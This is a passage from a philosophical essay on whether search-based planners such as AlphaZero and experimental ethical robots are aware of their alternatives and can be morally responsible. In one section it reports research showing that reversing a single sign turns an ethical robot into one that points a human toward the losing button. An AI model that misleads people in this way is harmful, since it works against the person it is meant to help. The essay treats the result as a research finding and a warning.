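In the last experiment, two robots headed for the hole from equal distances. A saved at least one of them in about 58 per cent of 33 runs, and both in 9 per cent. In one failed run, the planner favoured neither robot, and A went after both at once and reached neither in time. A succeeded because of small accidental differences in where and when the robots started, which sometimes led the planner to detect danger to one of them first.

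A person in this position would see that saving either one is better than saving neither, and would pick one. Winfield and colleagues could have programmed a rule for breaking ties, but they deliberately left it out because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one. The danger scores could not supply that basis, because they gave the planner no information except that the two robots were in equal danger.

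The researchers make modest claims for the robot. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, calls it minimally ethical, but not ethical in any formal sense that an ethicist might accept. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* quotes the verdict that it can attend to "one kind of moral consideration", a much weaker ability than choosing the right action all things considered.

Under Butlin's test, the robot is a planner but not an agent, because the researchers programmed its model of the world in advance and it learned nothing from its rescues. AlphaZero passes the test, which is awkward because its goal has no moral significance, whereas the robot's scores concern something that matters morally. However, the case that the scores mean anything apart from what the researchers meant by them is weaker for the robot than for AlphaZero.

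### Reversing the score

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) shows how much depends on how a program uses such a score. Two humanoid robots played a game with two buttons, which were represented by places on the floor. One button won the game and the other lost it. A red robot played a human who did not know which button was which, and a blue robot played her assistant, who did know.

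About once a second, the assistant's program compared five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. For each action, the program predicted where both robots would end up, then scored each robot's position by its distance from the losing button. The score was about 0.08 for a robot standing on that button and nearly 1 for a robot a metre away.

The researchers then changed a single line of code, which determined what the program tried to make as large as possible.

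| Version | Quantity the program maximises | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Points to the winning button if she is heading for the losing one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Goes to the winning button itself, even if it blocks her way |
| Aggressive | The human's score with the sign reversed | Points to the losing button if she is heading for the winning one |

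Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that anyone who builds an ethical robot also makes it easy to build an unethical one, and they doubt that it is wise to put such systems in driverless cars.

One minus sign was enough to turn the ethical robot against the human, but this does not show that the ethical version had no awareness of harm. Cruel people know that they are hurting others, and they are to blame partly because they know it. If John presses the button in order to hurt Mary, he understands what makes his action wrong at least as well as someone who refuses to press it. The ethical and aggressive robots make the same predictions about the human, so if either is aware of harm, both are. Any such awareness would have to be in the predictions, since the minus sign only changes how the program uses them.

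The program predicts only where the robots will be. It would make the same predictions and calculate the same scores if the losing button were a patch of wet paint or the edge of a cliff. The researchers know that a low score stands for a loss, but nothing in the robot connects the place on the floor with losing anything.

### Planning with several moral theories

A single score for harm also raises an old worry about whether one number can measure everything that matters. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) takes up the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's criticism of the assumption that it can. A trip to Hawaii is clearly worth more than an apple, but it is not clear how much more.

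Some researchers have therefore built planners that use more than one moral theory. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) claims to describe the first concrete implementation of the idea. In their system, each theory has a limited number of votes to use on the program's actions, and theories that people have more confidence in have more influence.

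*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) doesn't combine the theories into one total. It uses a standard example in which Hal, who is diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to take it.

In the simple version, Hal needs to survive for two hours until his next delivery. If he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60 per cent chance that both he and Carla live, 15 per cent that only Hal dies, 15 per cent that only Carla dies and 10 per cent that both die. If each death counts as −10, the expected score is −1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −5 for stealing and 0.84 × −10 = −8.4 for waiting. Stealing is therefore the better choice under a theory that counts only deaths, but Hal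 should wait under one that forbids any theft.

The planner first looks for plans that no other plan matches or beats in every respect. It then compares them using hypothetical retrospection, a method adapted from Hansson in which a person imagines looking back on her decision from each possible outcome. An outcome counts against a plan if another plan could have led to something better and also had better prospects when the decision was made. If Hal waits and dies, this objection applies because stealing offered better odds, but if he steals and both die, it does not apply on grounds of welfare because waiting offered worse odds. The planner weights each objection by the probability of the outcome it applies to and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

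Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a longer version, with a delivery after 200 minutes and a decision every ten minutes. Hal might be caught on the way, and he could leave money for Carla.

| Theories and their ranking | Plan chosen | Weighted objections |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked first | Steal | 0 |
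| Both ranked equally, plus a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |

When the researchers replaced the ban with a rule that allowed theft with compensation, Hal left as much money as he could. The calculations took less than a tenth of a second, but the problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time. The amount of calculation grows very quickly with the size of the problem, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the method only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

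They also describe a problem with planners that pursue moral scores. If giving to charity always improves the moral score of a program that manages a company's investments, the program might keep giving until the company is bankrupt. They prevent this with a budget that limits how much the planner may spend before it reaches its ordinary goal.

Kolker and colleagues' planner comes closer than AlphaZero to what Levy requires. It keeps Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and the theft separate, so McCarthy's complaint about comparing only a single score for each option does not apply to it. Its objections also combine the two parts of Levy's requirement, since each depends on whether another plan was available and whether that plan was better in some morally important way. This is quite a detailed account of how awareness of alternatives might work.

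However, people supply the moral content. Kolker and colleagues let owners, regulators or the people affected choose and rank the theories, and a person specifies in the program which events count as theft and how bad a death is. The planner would produce the same plan with the same score if somebody replaced Carla with a water tank and stealing with opening a valve.

### When a harm score would be more than a number

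Most people know that arsenic is poisonous only because somebody told them, and they are still aware of it. So it isn't enough to object that people supplied the robot's danger ratings or Hal's probabilities. But someone who learns that arsenic is poisonous connects this with much else that she knows, such as that it would also kill the dog, that a victim needs a doctor and that the family would grieve. Her belief is about poison partly because of these connections. A danger rating of 10 has no such connections in the planner and only affects which action the planner picks.

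A designer might try to do better by training a planner on harm, as AlphaZero trains on results. The simplest way would be to subtract a penalty from the reward. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the penalty for injuring somebody is 0.5. A guaranteed win that injures someone is then worth 0.5. So is a plan that injures nobody and has a 75 per cent chance of winning, since 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Both plans would have the same trained value, so the planner could not use it to distinguish the harmful plan from the harmless one. The planner would often avoid injuries, but its scores would not represent any particular option as injuring anyone.

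The planner would need a separate forecast of injuries. Suppose it learned one from real accidents, and training corrected the forecast whenever somebody got hurt after the planner had rated an action safe. This forecast would be about injury, whatever its designers called it, for the same reason that AlphaZero's value is about winning. If the search predicted an injury from one action and none from another, the planner would have a functional analogue of John's belief that pressing the button would hurt Mary and that leaving it alone would not.

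The analogue would be narrow, since the forecast might serve only to choose the next action. It would also concern injury rather than wrongness, so it might satisfy philosophers who require only awareness of what makes an action wrong, but not those who require a belief that the action is wrong.

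## Whether the moves are represented as open to the program

Levy requires an agent to believe that alternatives are available to her. Listing the alternatives is not enough to meet this requirement. A railway timetable lists the trains that leave a station, but it does not represent any of them as a train that somebody can catch. A traveller who reads it and thinks "I could take the 9.15" adds that belief. AlphaZero's tree has an entry for each legal move in the current position, with a prior, a visit count and a mean value. To meet Levy's requirement, these entries would have to function something like the traveller's thought.

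A person deciding whether to take the train thinks both that taking it is possible and that she is the one who could take it. A program might have a functional analogue of the first thought without the second.

### Having choices and knowing about them

McCarthy distinguishes having choices from being conscious of them, which he thinks requires more structure. An agent's choices are the results it could bring about in its situation, whether or not it knows about them. In McCarthy's example, a chess player knows she can force checkmate in three moves because the newspaper's chess column says so, but she has not yet worked out how.

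To define what an agent can do, he imagines cutting the wires that carry its output and letting somebody else supply the signals. The agent can bring about a result if some sequence of signals on those wires would produce it. He illustrates this with three machines. The second machine holds a number, which starts at 0. At each step it adds to that number whatever the first machine sends, plus twice whatever the third sends. The first machine always starts by sending a 2, so the second goes from 0 to 2. Its number never falls, so it will never hold a 1. If somebody cut the first machine's wire and sent a 1 instead, the second machine would hold a 1. So the first machine can put the second into that state, but won't. The third machine can't, because the first machine's 2 arrives whatever the third one sends.

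All three machines are deterministic, so this "can" is compatible with determinism. It also depends only on how an agent is connected to the world. Somebody who cut the wire between AlphaZero and the board could send any legal move along it, including a winning move the program would never have found. She could do the same with a program that looks up its moves in a table, or one that picks them at random. By this definition, all chess programs connected to the same board have the same choices.

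McCarthy accepts that the definition gives odd results for people. If the cut comes at a man's joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of movements would get him over it. If it comes at the nerves leading to his muscles, he can't, but he can ride a unicycle, even if he never learned. If it comes at an imagined "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain, he can't dial the president's private number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy thinks each of these notions is useful for some purpose.

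Which moves AlphaZero can play depends on what stays fixed. If only the board position and the rules stay fixed, it can play any legal move. If the trained network also stays fixed and only the number of simulations varies, it can play only the moves that a search of some length would choose. If the number of simulations and the random settings stay fixed too, it can play only the move it does play, so saying that it "can" play that move adds nothing to saying that it does.

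None of these senses requires the program to know what its choices are. According to McCarthy, chess programs have many choices but very limited knowledge of them as a set. A human player can also think about her moves as a whole. She may notice that her position is "cramped", meaning that nearly all her moves are disastrous, and she may try to cramp her opponent's. A robot with this ability could conclude that it had too few options and arrange to have more next time.

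AlphaZero's network may well give low values to cramped positions, because players tend to lose from them. But a cramped position and a position with a pawn missing can both get a value of −0.3, and nothing in that number distinguishes them. Neither the selection rule nor the final choice uses a count of the decent moves available.

This limitation matters less for blame, where one known alternative is enough, than it did for McCarthy, who wanted to make robots more useful and left credit and blame aside.

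### The "could" in a search

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an ordinary search contains what people mean by "could". *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) starts from a simple planning program with a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. The program builds up a collection of states it has found a way to reach. If it has a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley to the collection. It has to count its basic actions as reachable from the start, or it would have nothing to search. Once the collection includes the goal, the program has a plan.

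Yudkowsky suggests that people plan in a similar way, and that feeling able to do something is what the label "reachable" feels like from the inside. A woman who says she could step off a cliff means that she would end up over the edge if she wanted to and acted on it. This can be true even if, given the way her brain works, it is physically impossible for her ever to want to. McCarthy had similarly traced the sensation of free will to people's ability to observe their own thinking at the stage when they have identified their choices.

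A search also has to consider actions that the program will not take. It assumes that the program will output a particular action, works out what would follow, and does the same for other actions before it returns one of them. Yudkowsky points out that all but one of these assumptions will be false, and that the procedure cannot determine which one is true until it has finished.

AlphaZero fits this description well. Each simulation begins with a move the program may never play, and the final choice depends on a comparison that is still incomplete. Each legal move at the root has an entry, which works like the label "reachable" because the selection rule can follow only moves that have one.

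The tic-tac-toe table directly outputs the only action it could output, and so does AlphaZero's raw network, so Yudkowsky overstates his case when he claims that nobody can write such a decision procedure. His account therefore supports crediting a program with this kind of "could" while it searches, but not merely for playing well.

He also notes that people can rule out possibilities in bulk. Suppose somebody has to cover one of three boards with dominoes, and each board has 24 squares to cover. She could try one arrangement after another, or she could colour the squares alternately grey and yellow, so that every domino must cover one of each. If only the third board has equal numbers of grey and yellow squares, she can rule out every arrangement on the other two at once.

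The woman with the dominoes concludes that something is impossible, and AlphaZero's search has no comparable step. The rules exclude illegal moves one at a time, and a low prior probability only makes the search try a legal move later.

### Two chess programs on one computer

Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett also use chess programs to explain "could", but they do so by looking at how a program behaves across similar cases. In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010), they argue that people who think determinism rules out free will are confused about possibility. In a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, they compare a deterministic universe to a computer playing games of chess.

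In one example, two different chess programs play each other repeatedly on the same computer. The games vary because the programs use random numbers at some points. But the computer produces these numbers by a fixed calculation, so if somebody restarts it, the whole series of games repeats exactly.

Suppose a chess program loses a game that castling would have saved. Taylor and Dennett think we should judge what the program was able to do by looking at cases that differ slightly from the actual one, rather than at replays with every detail the same, in which it would never castle. If it castles in many of the slightly different cases, it could have castled here. A program that never castles because its programmer left castling out could not have. Both programs are equally deterministic, so determinism can't explain the difference.

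This is a sensible way to find out what a program can do, which a programmer trying to improve it would need to know. But it would give the same result for a program that picked at random between two stored moves and never represented either as an option. It supports the claim that AlphaZero *has* alternatives, in the sense that a belief in them would be true. Levy's requirement concerns the belief, which can be absent even when the alternatives exist, as it was for the night porter in the flooding cellar, who had an unlocked door behind him but didn't believe he did.

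### List's conditions for free will

Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. Its beliefs and desires must also make the difference to what it does, so that it would act differently without them and the same way with them in similar circumstances. List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as meeting them.

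List doesn't think deterministic algorithms are an obstacle, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Only one move is possible given the exact contents of AlphaZero's memory, including its random settings, but several are possible given only the position and the fact that a strong program is trying to win. He holds that the second kind of description is the one relevant to free will. Economists work at that level when they explain a shopper's purchases by her preferences among the goods on offer, without mentioning her neurons.

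Yet List denies that an ordinary chess computer has free will. He thinks its behaviour can be explained just as well without mentioning choice, by describing it as a device that takes each position to exactly one next position. He treats a thermostat in the same way. In a footnote he mentions the possible reply that this description has not really eliminated choice if nobody can state the rule without referring to the program's scores. He also allows that some AI systems may be too complex to explain in practice without appealing to agency.

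That exception seems to cover AlphaZero. A complete list of its moves would be accurate, but nobody could write it out, and the only way to find an entry would be to run the search. Someone who asks why AlphaZero pushed a pawn to d5 rather than to c6 against Stockfish learns more from an account of where the two moves lead than from a printout of the network's settings.

The verdict also depends on how strict the test is. In late 2024, List would attribute free will to a system only if explaining it required treating it as an agent. In his March 2025 version, treating it as an agent only has to explain the system better than not doing so. AlphaZero has a better chance of passing the later test, since someone could in principle trace every calculation without mentioning a choice.

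A program could meet List's second condition without meeting Levy's requirement. List's condition concerns alternatives that an observer has good reason to attribute to a system. The system has to evaluate these alternatives somehow, perhaps quickly and instinctively, but it doesn't have to represent them as open to it. List also separates free will from moral responsibility, which he thinks requires a capacity for moral cognition as well.

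### What a deliberator has to believe

Philosophers have asked more directly what a person must believe about her options to deliberate. Peter van Inwagen imagines someone in a room with two doors who believes that one is locked but doesn't know which. She can deliberate about which door to try, but it is hard to see how she could deliberate about which door to leave by. Van Inwagen concludes that anyone who deliberates believes that each of her options is possible for her. If "possible" means that nothing has determined which option she will take, a determinist holds contradictory beliefs whenever she deliberates.

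Tomis Kapitan, Dana Nelkin and Derk Pereboom each describe a belief that a determinist can hold consistently. In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (1986), Kapitan makes openness relative to what the deliberator believes. The deliberator presumes that she would do each action if she chose it, and that nothing she already believes settles which one she will choose.

Halfway through a search, AlphaZero meets the second part of this condition in a thin sense, because the numbers in the tree do not yet settle which move will get the most visits. But a parked car also contains no information about where its owner will drive it next, and nobody would say that it presumes its future is open. Unlike the car, a program can decide by reasoning. McCarthy thinks that because such a program has not yet computed what it will do, it is appropriate for it to count as possible whatever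 its outputs could achieve. AlphaZero does something like this when it keeps running simulations of several moves.

The basic search procedure also keeps running simulations after the result is settled. Suppose a search is limited to 800 simulations, and after 700 the leading move has 450 visits and the next has 200. The remaining 100 simulations cannot change the choice, but the procedure runs them anyway. If whether a move is open depends on everything that follows from the stored numbers, the other moves stopped being open before the search ended.

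In *A Compatibilist Account of the Epistemic Conditions on Rational Deliberation* (2008), Pereboom requires that the deliberator not be certain what she will do. Each option must also be consistent with everything she takes as settled, or at least she must not believe that it is inconsistent. A person who has overlooked an implication of her own beliefs can therefore still deliberate. AlphaZero has likewise inferred nothing from its 450 visits, so by this standard the choice stays open until the search stops.

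Pereboom's second condition is that the agent must believe that if her deliberation led her to judge one option best, she would normally take it on that basis. In *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility* (2011), Nelkin similarly requires a deliberator to believe that her own deliberation will explain which option she takes.

AlphaZero's search explains why it makes the moves it does, but the tree contains information only about chess positions, not about the search or its effects. Suppose the program plays on a real board with a mechanical arm too weak to lift the queen. It will keep searching and choosing queen moves, and the queen will stay where it is. A person with the same problem would soon stop counting queen moves among the things she could do, or ask somebody to make them for her. Programmers could delete queen moves from the list of legal moves, but the program would then treat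 moves the arm can't make exactly like moves the rules forbid.

A chess player believes that her hand will carry out her decision, even though she rarely thinks about it. The belief is dispositional, and she becomes aware of it when her hand goes numb. In AlphaZero, an instruction that runs after the search plays the move with the most visits, and the search has no information about that instruction.

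Kapitan's word "presumption" may be weak enough to cover something designers built in. On that generous reading, AlphaZero has a functional analogue of what he requires. Nelkin and Pereboom, however, require a belief about deliberation, and nothing in AlphaZero functions as such a belief.

### Marking an outcome as merely possible

In *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts*, the psychologists Brian Leahy and Susan Carey (2020) draw a more basic distinction, between imagining what will happen next and representing an outcome as merely possible. A creature may imagine what will happen next and act on it without any idea that something else might happen instead. Representing outcomes as merely possible lets it keep two incompatible outcomes in mind without expecting both.

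Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf (2016) gave 90 children aged two to four a chance to catch an object dropped into a forked tube. The tube had one opening at the top and two at the bottom, so a child could be sure of a catch only by covering both lower openings. None of the youngest children did this the first time, but most of the four-year-olds did. The eight apes tested behaved like the two-year-olds.

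Leahy and Carey suggest that the younger children simulate one outcome, such as the object coming out on the left, and treat it as what will happen. An older child marks each outcome as possible and prepares for both. Alternatively, a two-year-old may find it hard to use both hands at once or to hold back from reaching for the opening she thought of first.

A single simulation in AlphaZero resembles the younger child's reasoning, because it follows one line of play as if the game would go that way. The whole search is more like covering both openings. If the opponent has two strong replies to a move, simulations through both of them lower the move's average value, and a move that deals with both threats will score better.

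It is less clear whether the search marks the replies as merely possible. It stores incompatible moves together and treats them as competitors. It also keeps the tree separate from the record of the real game, so it never treats a simulated capture as one that has happened. Both features serve part of the function of marking a move as merely possible. But a child who understands that the object might come out on the left can also infer that it does not have to come out on the right. The search makes no such inferences, and a tally of repeated simulations can guide preparation without them. AlphaZero seems to have a functional analogue of preparing for several possibilities, without a concept of possibility.

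### Whose moves they are

Yudkowsky warns against confusing two senses of "could". A man who says he could have a heart attack at any time means that there is some chance of it, not that he could have one whenever he wanted. In chess, the opponent's replies are possible in the first sense, as things that may happen, while a player's own moves are also possible in the second. AlphaZero's tree stores both players' moves in the same format.

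In *First-person Representations and Responsible Agency in AI*, the philosopher Miguel Ángel Sebastián (2021) sees no difficulty in principle with representing alternatives or consequences, since AI systems already predict the results of different courses of action, such as buying or selling shares. He also thinks a program could represent which actions are right and wrong, by pairing actions and circumstances with verdicts. He is less sure that a system can be aware of an action as its own, and he thinks this is the main obstacle to responsible machines.

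In his example, Marta takes a substance that changes the colour of her nose if she has COVID-19. She looks in the mirror, but a change in the light misleads her, and she goes to the cinema believing she is well. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19". If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she may believe what the neighbour says without believing "I am going to the cinema with COVID-19". She would then not be responsible for going out while infected, even though she knows that infected people should stay at home.

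More objective information would not necessarily help. Sebastián adapts an argument from the philosopher David Lewis in which two robots, C-3PO and R2-D2, know every objective fact about their surroundings, including that C-3PO is talking and R2-D2 is beeping. Each robot might still not know which of the two it is.

AlphaZero's tree raises the same problem. Suppose two copies of the program play each other, and both search while White is to move. White's copy is choosing its move, and Black's copy is predicting that choice so it can start planning its reply. If they have the same settings, they build identical trees. Yet the moves at the root are things White's copy can do, while for Black's copy they are things its opponent may do. So whatever makes the moves White's own options must lie outside the tree, in what each copy does with the result.

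A defender of the program could reply that this is enough. A hungry animal doesn't need to think "I am hungry" to eat. Its hunger concerns the animal itself because it guides only that animal's behaviour. Similarly, the moves at the root belong to the copy of the program playing White because that copy will play one of them.

This explains why a search serves the program that runs it, and may count as a functional analogue of a small part of first-person thought. It would not cover Marta's case, in which she has to recognize that a fact about somebody called Marta is about her. AlphaZero can't make that connection or fail to make it, because it has no representation of itself as one of the players in the world.

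Some programs do distinguish the two sides. The attacker that Wang and colleagues trained used KataGo's network only for KataGo's replies, so its tree would change if the players swapped places. But Sebastián denies that a tag or name attached only to the subject is enough for first-person awareness, even if the subject knows the name, as Marta does.

He leaves open whether a machine could have such awareness, because philosophers have no satisfactory theory of what it requires. Some explain it by conscious experience, which he thinks replaces one mystery with a greater one. Others deny that first-person representation is a special kind of representation, and he grants that if they are right, much of the reluctance to hold AI responsible is unjustified. His own earlier work ties basic first-person representation to self-maintenance, the way living things preserve the conditions for their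 own survival. On that approach, a machine would have to maintain itself to have first-person representation, and he sees no reason in principle why one couldn't.

In *Can A Robot Have Free Will?* (2017), Farnsworth sets a similar condition for free will. He requires an agent to generate its options from an internal model of itself that can calculate its future states under its possible responses. He also requires the agent to be organisationally closed, roughly in the way that an organism's parts produce and sustain one another. Only living organisms are known to meet all his criteria. AlphaZero models the board, not itself, and losing a game does not affect the program's chances of continuing to run.

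Farina (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness*, accepts Sebastián's requirement and adds a more basic one. She argues that to represent herself as the agent of an action, a person must first have a minimal self, a sense that her experiences belong to her. In her example, Eva throws a cricket ball at a shop window without being aware that she is the one throwing it. A recording might be enough to hold her partly responsible in law. But if somebody asks Eva why she threw the ball, she will reply that she didn't, and Farina thinks it would be unreasonable to hold her morally responsible. This would be true even if Eva had been considering whether to throw it, because her deliberation is no longer connected to her action.

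This sense of ownership usually comes with a living body, so Farina suggests that building machines partly from living cells might be one way to provide it. She describes a swimming robot with rat heart tissue on a gold skeleton, and "xenobots" made from frog skin cells, which can swim and respond to light. She leaves open whether any of them has a sense of ownership. Even if a xenobot had one, responding to light would not show that it compared alternatives. AlphaZero compares alternatives without a body, and it seems that a system could have either a sense of ownership or the ability to compare alternatives without having the other.

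Keshet's argument about language models in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) goes furthest against counting search as weighing alternatives. He holds that a responsible agent must be able to make commitments, which requires states that mean something to the agent itself and the ability to take its actions as its own and answer for them. He argues that transformers trained to predict the next piece of text lack both, and that picking the next word at random from a set of probabilities makes a model's output vary without making the model the author of anything.

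Keshet also denies that models using a tree search over candidate answers deliberate, because he thinks they select answers by likelihood, consistency or a score that somebody else has defined, and not by recognising reasons as reasons. List would object that a low-level description in terms of statistics does not rule out a high-level one in terms of choice, just as a description of neurons does not rule out one in terms of a person's reasons. Keshet needs a further argument that the high-level description is false, and his strongest candidate is that the models lack a sense of authorship.

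Only part of Keshet's case carries over to AlphaZero. He objects that a text-only model learns only how symbols relate to other symbols, but AlphaZero's values come from the results of games. It also doesn't draw its moves at random in matches. His point about self-attribution still applies, though. When AlphaZero pushed the pawn to d5, its tree still held an entry for c6. The entries for the two moves together come close to McCarthy's "I can, but I won't", except that nothing in the program represents the "I".

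## Whether the program can use what its search found

AlphaZero would have deleted its entry for c6 as soon as it pushed the pawn to d5 because, like AlphaGo Zero, it keeps only the part of the tree below the move it plays. John, by contrast, still knows an hour after pressing the button that he could have left it alone.

### What happens to the tree

Suppose a search runs 800 simulations and 450 of them go through the move the program plays. The program deletes the results of the other 350, including all the results for the moves it didn't play. When the opponent replies, the program keeps only the branch for that reply. If 300 of the 450 simulations went through that reply, the next search starts with their results, which concern only the moves now open to the program.

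Many programs keep even less. *Geometry-Aware MCTS for Extremal Problems in Combinatorial Geometry* (2026) notes that standard versions of the search typically discard the whole tree after each decision. Its program keeps the chosen branch to avoid repeating work and deletes the others to save memory. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) describes a program that keeps a branch only if the situation stored there matches the real one. If several branches match, it can keep the deepest. Both methods keep branches to save effort in the next search, and rejected moves rarely help with that.

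What the program can do with the entries while it has them matters more than their later deletion. The deletion doesn't show that the program was unaware of its alternatives, since a person can be aware of her options and forget them a minute after acting.

| Search results | What AlphaZero does with them |
|---|---|
| Priors, means and visit counts throughout the tree | Chooses the path of the next simulation |
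| Visit counts of the current moves | Chooses the move and, in training, adjusts the network's priors |
| Values of the current position and the best move | Decides whether to resign |
| Everything below the moves that both sides play | Starts the next search |

According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, AlphaZero resigned its match games when it estimated its chance of winning at 5 per cent. It did not search during its opponent's turns, so the tree stayed unchanged in memory until its own next turn.

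Training uses very little of the search tree. In the earlier example, move C ended with 17 per cent of the visits and a mean of 0.35. The training record would include the 17 per cent, but not the mean, the replies that produced it or the search's forecast for the position. A rejected move can still affect later games through its prior, which is a little like John acting differently next time. But this happens only during training. Search results for a rejected move in one match don't affect the next.

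Designers can add other uses for search results. *ReZero* (2024) searches recorded play in reverse order. If one position led to another, it searches the later position first and passes the resulting value to the search of the earlier one, which then doesn't need to examine that branch again. This resembles hindsight, but the program reuses the value only where its designers arranged for it to, and the purpose is to save time.

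### Reading the tree from outside

Silver and colleagues could publish snapshots of AlphaZero's search because they could copy the numbers out of it, but this doesn't show that the program itself can use those numbers. Investigators can read an aeroplane's flight recorder after an accident, for example, even though the pilot can't consult it to decide how to land.

A programmer could easily add a command that displays the second most visited move. A user could then press a key and see "c6". The command would make this information easier to see, but it would not change how the program chooses its moves.

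A program often cannot use results from one part of the tree even in another part of the same tree. White may be able to reach the same position by bringing out a knight and then a bishop, or the bishop and then the knight. Stockfish stores its results in a table so it can reuse them when it reaches a position by a different route. AlphaZero has no such table. If it finds a strong reply after one order of moves, it may have to find it again after the other. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) addresses this by letting two routes lead to a single stored position.

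Stockfish also tries a move early if it worked well elsewhere in the search. A human player does something similar when she notices that her king has no escape square and bears it in mind while considering every other move. AlphaZero's network may detect the danger in each position separately, but the search has no way to record it once and use that information in every other position.

### Access and experience

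In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two kinds of consciousness. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller summarise the distinction in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI* (2021). A mental state is access-conscious, roughly, if its content is available for forming beliefs and for the rational control of action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in that state.

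Experience and access usually occur together. A woman with a toothache feels the pain and can also tell her dentist about it, infer that she should chew on the other side, and decide to take a tablet. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether people can have experience without access.

Levy's 2014 book *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* is mainly about access. It responds to evidence that information outside people's consciousness often shapes what they do. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's summary of the book, some psychologists have concluded that people are conscious of very few of the facts they respond to. If responsibility requires consciousness of those facts, people may be responsible for much less than they suppose.

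Levy holds that the information must be personally available. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller quote his definition, which requires that the agent be able to "effortlessly and easily retrieve it for use in reasoning" and that the information be "online", which they explain as actually helping to guide what the agent does. In their example, an absent-minded driver gets home safely while thinking about something else. She could easily call to mind the speed of the car in front, and this information affects how she drives.

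AlphaZero's entry for c6 meets these conditions to different degrees.

**Guiding behaviour.** The entry was online during the search, since its numbers helped to determine where the simulations went and which move AlphaZero played.

**Easy retrieval.** AlphaZero easily retrieves the entry for c6, because its selection rule reads it at the start of every simulation. But as Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller explain Levy's view, a wide range of cues should be able to prompt retrieval. A horn, a pedestrian or a passenger's question might make a driver think about the car in front. AlphaZero retrieves the entry only when its procedure reaches the step that reads it.

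The program combines each new value with earlier ones and changes its search accordingly. This could count as a simple inference from evidence. But the program cannot infer from the entry that it has a safe alternative to d5, or that its opponent has overlooked something.

### Whether guiding the choice is enough

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that AI systems can meet Levy's standard. If a system has representations and acts by performing computations on them, it can use the information in them to make inferences and guide its behaviour. They conclude that the information is personally available to the system. They ask whether anything prevents AI systems in general from being responsible, and deliberately avoid discussing particular systems. Their argument gives a reason to think some program could meet the standard, but AlphaZero might still fail it.

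Information can guide behaviour without being available for much else. An experienced typist finds the letter G without looking, but she may be unable to say which letter is to the left of it or to draw a keyboard. If guiding action were enough for awareness, she would be as aware of where F is as John is that he could leave the button alone.

AlphaZero's search results do not become generally available just because it has several fixed uses for them, though this might make it seem better off than the typist. By contrast, John can use his belief for purposes that nobody prepared it for. He can mention it in an apology, or realise that the same option was open to his brother.

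There is a better case for AlphaZero. Suppose the search has finished, and an operator removes d5 from the list of legal moves because playing it would give somebody an electric shock. If c6 has the next highest visit count, the program can play it without searching again. The visit count for c6 has then helped prevent a harm that no programmer anticipated.

But the operator had to connect the shock with d5 and decide that it mattered. The program would respond the same way if he had removed the move as a joke. When John learns that Mary is on the treadmill, he can himself combine this with his belief that he could leave the button alone. That is a large part of why others can reasonably expect him to leave it alone.

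Block's notion of access shows the same limitation. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller describe access as availability to a broad variety of "consuming systems", the parts of a mind that use information. Levy expects that the information personally available to people is also available this widely, but he considers this an open empirical question. AlphaZero's consuming systems are the few procedures in the table above. None of them plans other activities, makes reports, or morally evaluates what the program has done.

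Volkov (2016), in *The “Consciousness Thesis” and Moral Responsibility in Neil Levy’s Research*, interprets Levy more strictly, as using "consciousness" for information that affects an agent's behaviour and that the agent can report in words. Levy bases this on the global workspace model, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. AlphaZero does not meet this standard, because it outputs only moves.

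The workspace model also has implications for bias in people. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, a review for The Philosophers' Magazine, Timmerman and Clancy (2015) discuss people who unconsciously associate men with careers and women with families, which may lead them to prefer male job applicants. Levy regards this association as a belief about statistics with no moral content, so he thinks it does not reflect badly on their character and they are not blameworthy for the actions it produces. Timmerman and Clancy note that opponents could reply that the brain can still broadcast many attitudes it is not currently broadcasting.

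AlphaZero's prior is also a learned statistical association, between positions and moves. But the reply would not work for AlphaZero, because the program has no workspace that could make the prior available to other systems, and adding one would make it a different program.

### Whether responsibility requires feeling

Some philosophers think access would not be enough, however widely a program could use its information. In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms cannot be morally responsible because they feel nothing. She compares them with philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people but have no experiences, and considers whether such a creature could be a moral agent.

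She argues that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing from experience what pain is. For a system without feelings, values can at most be items on a list, perhaps each with a number for its importance. She concludes that such a system cannot really value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons.

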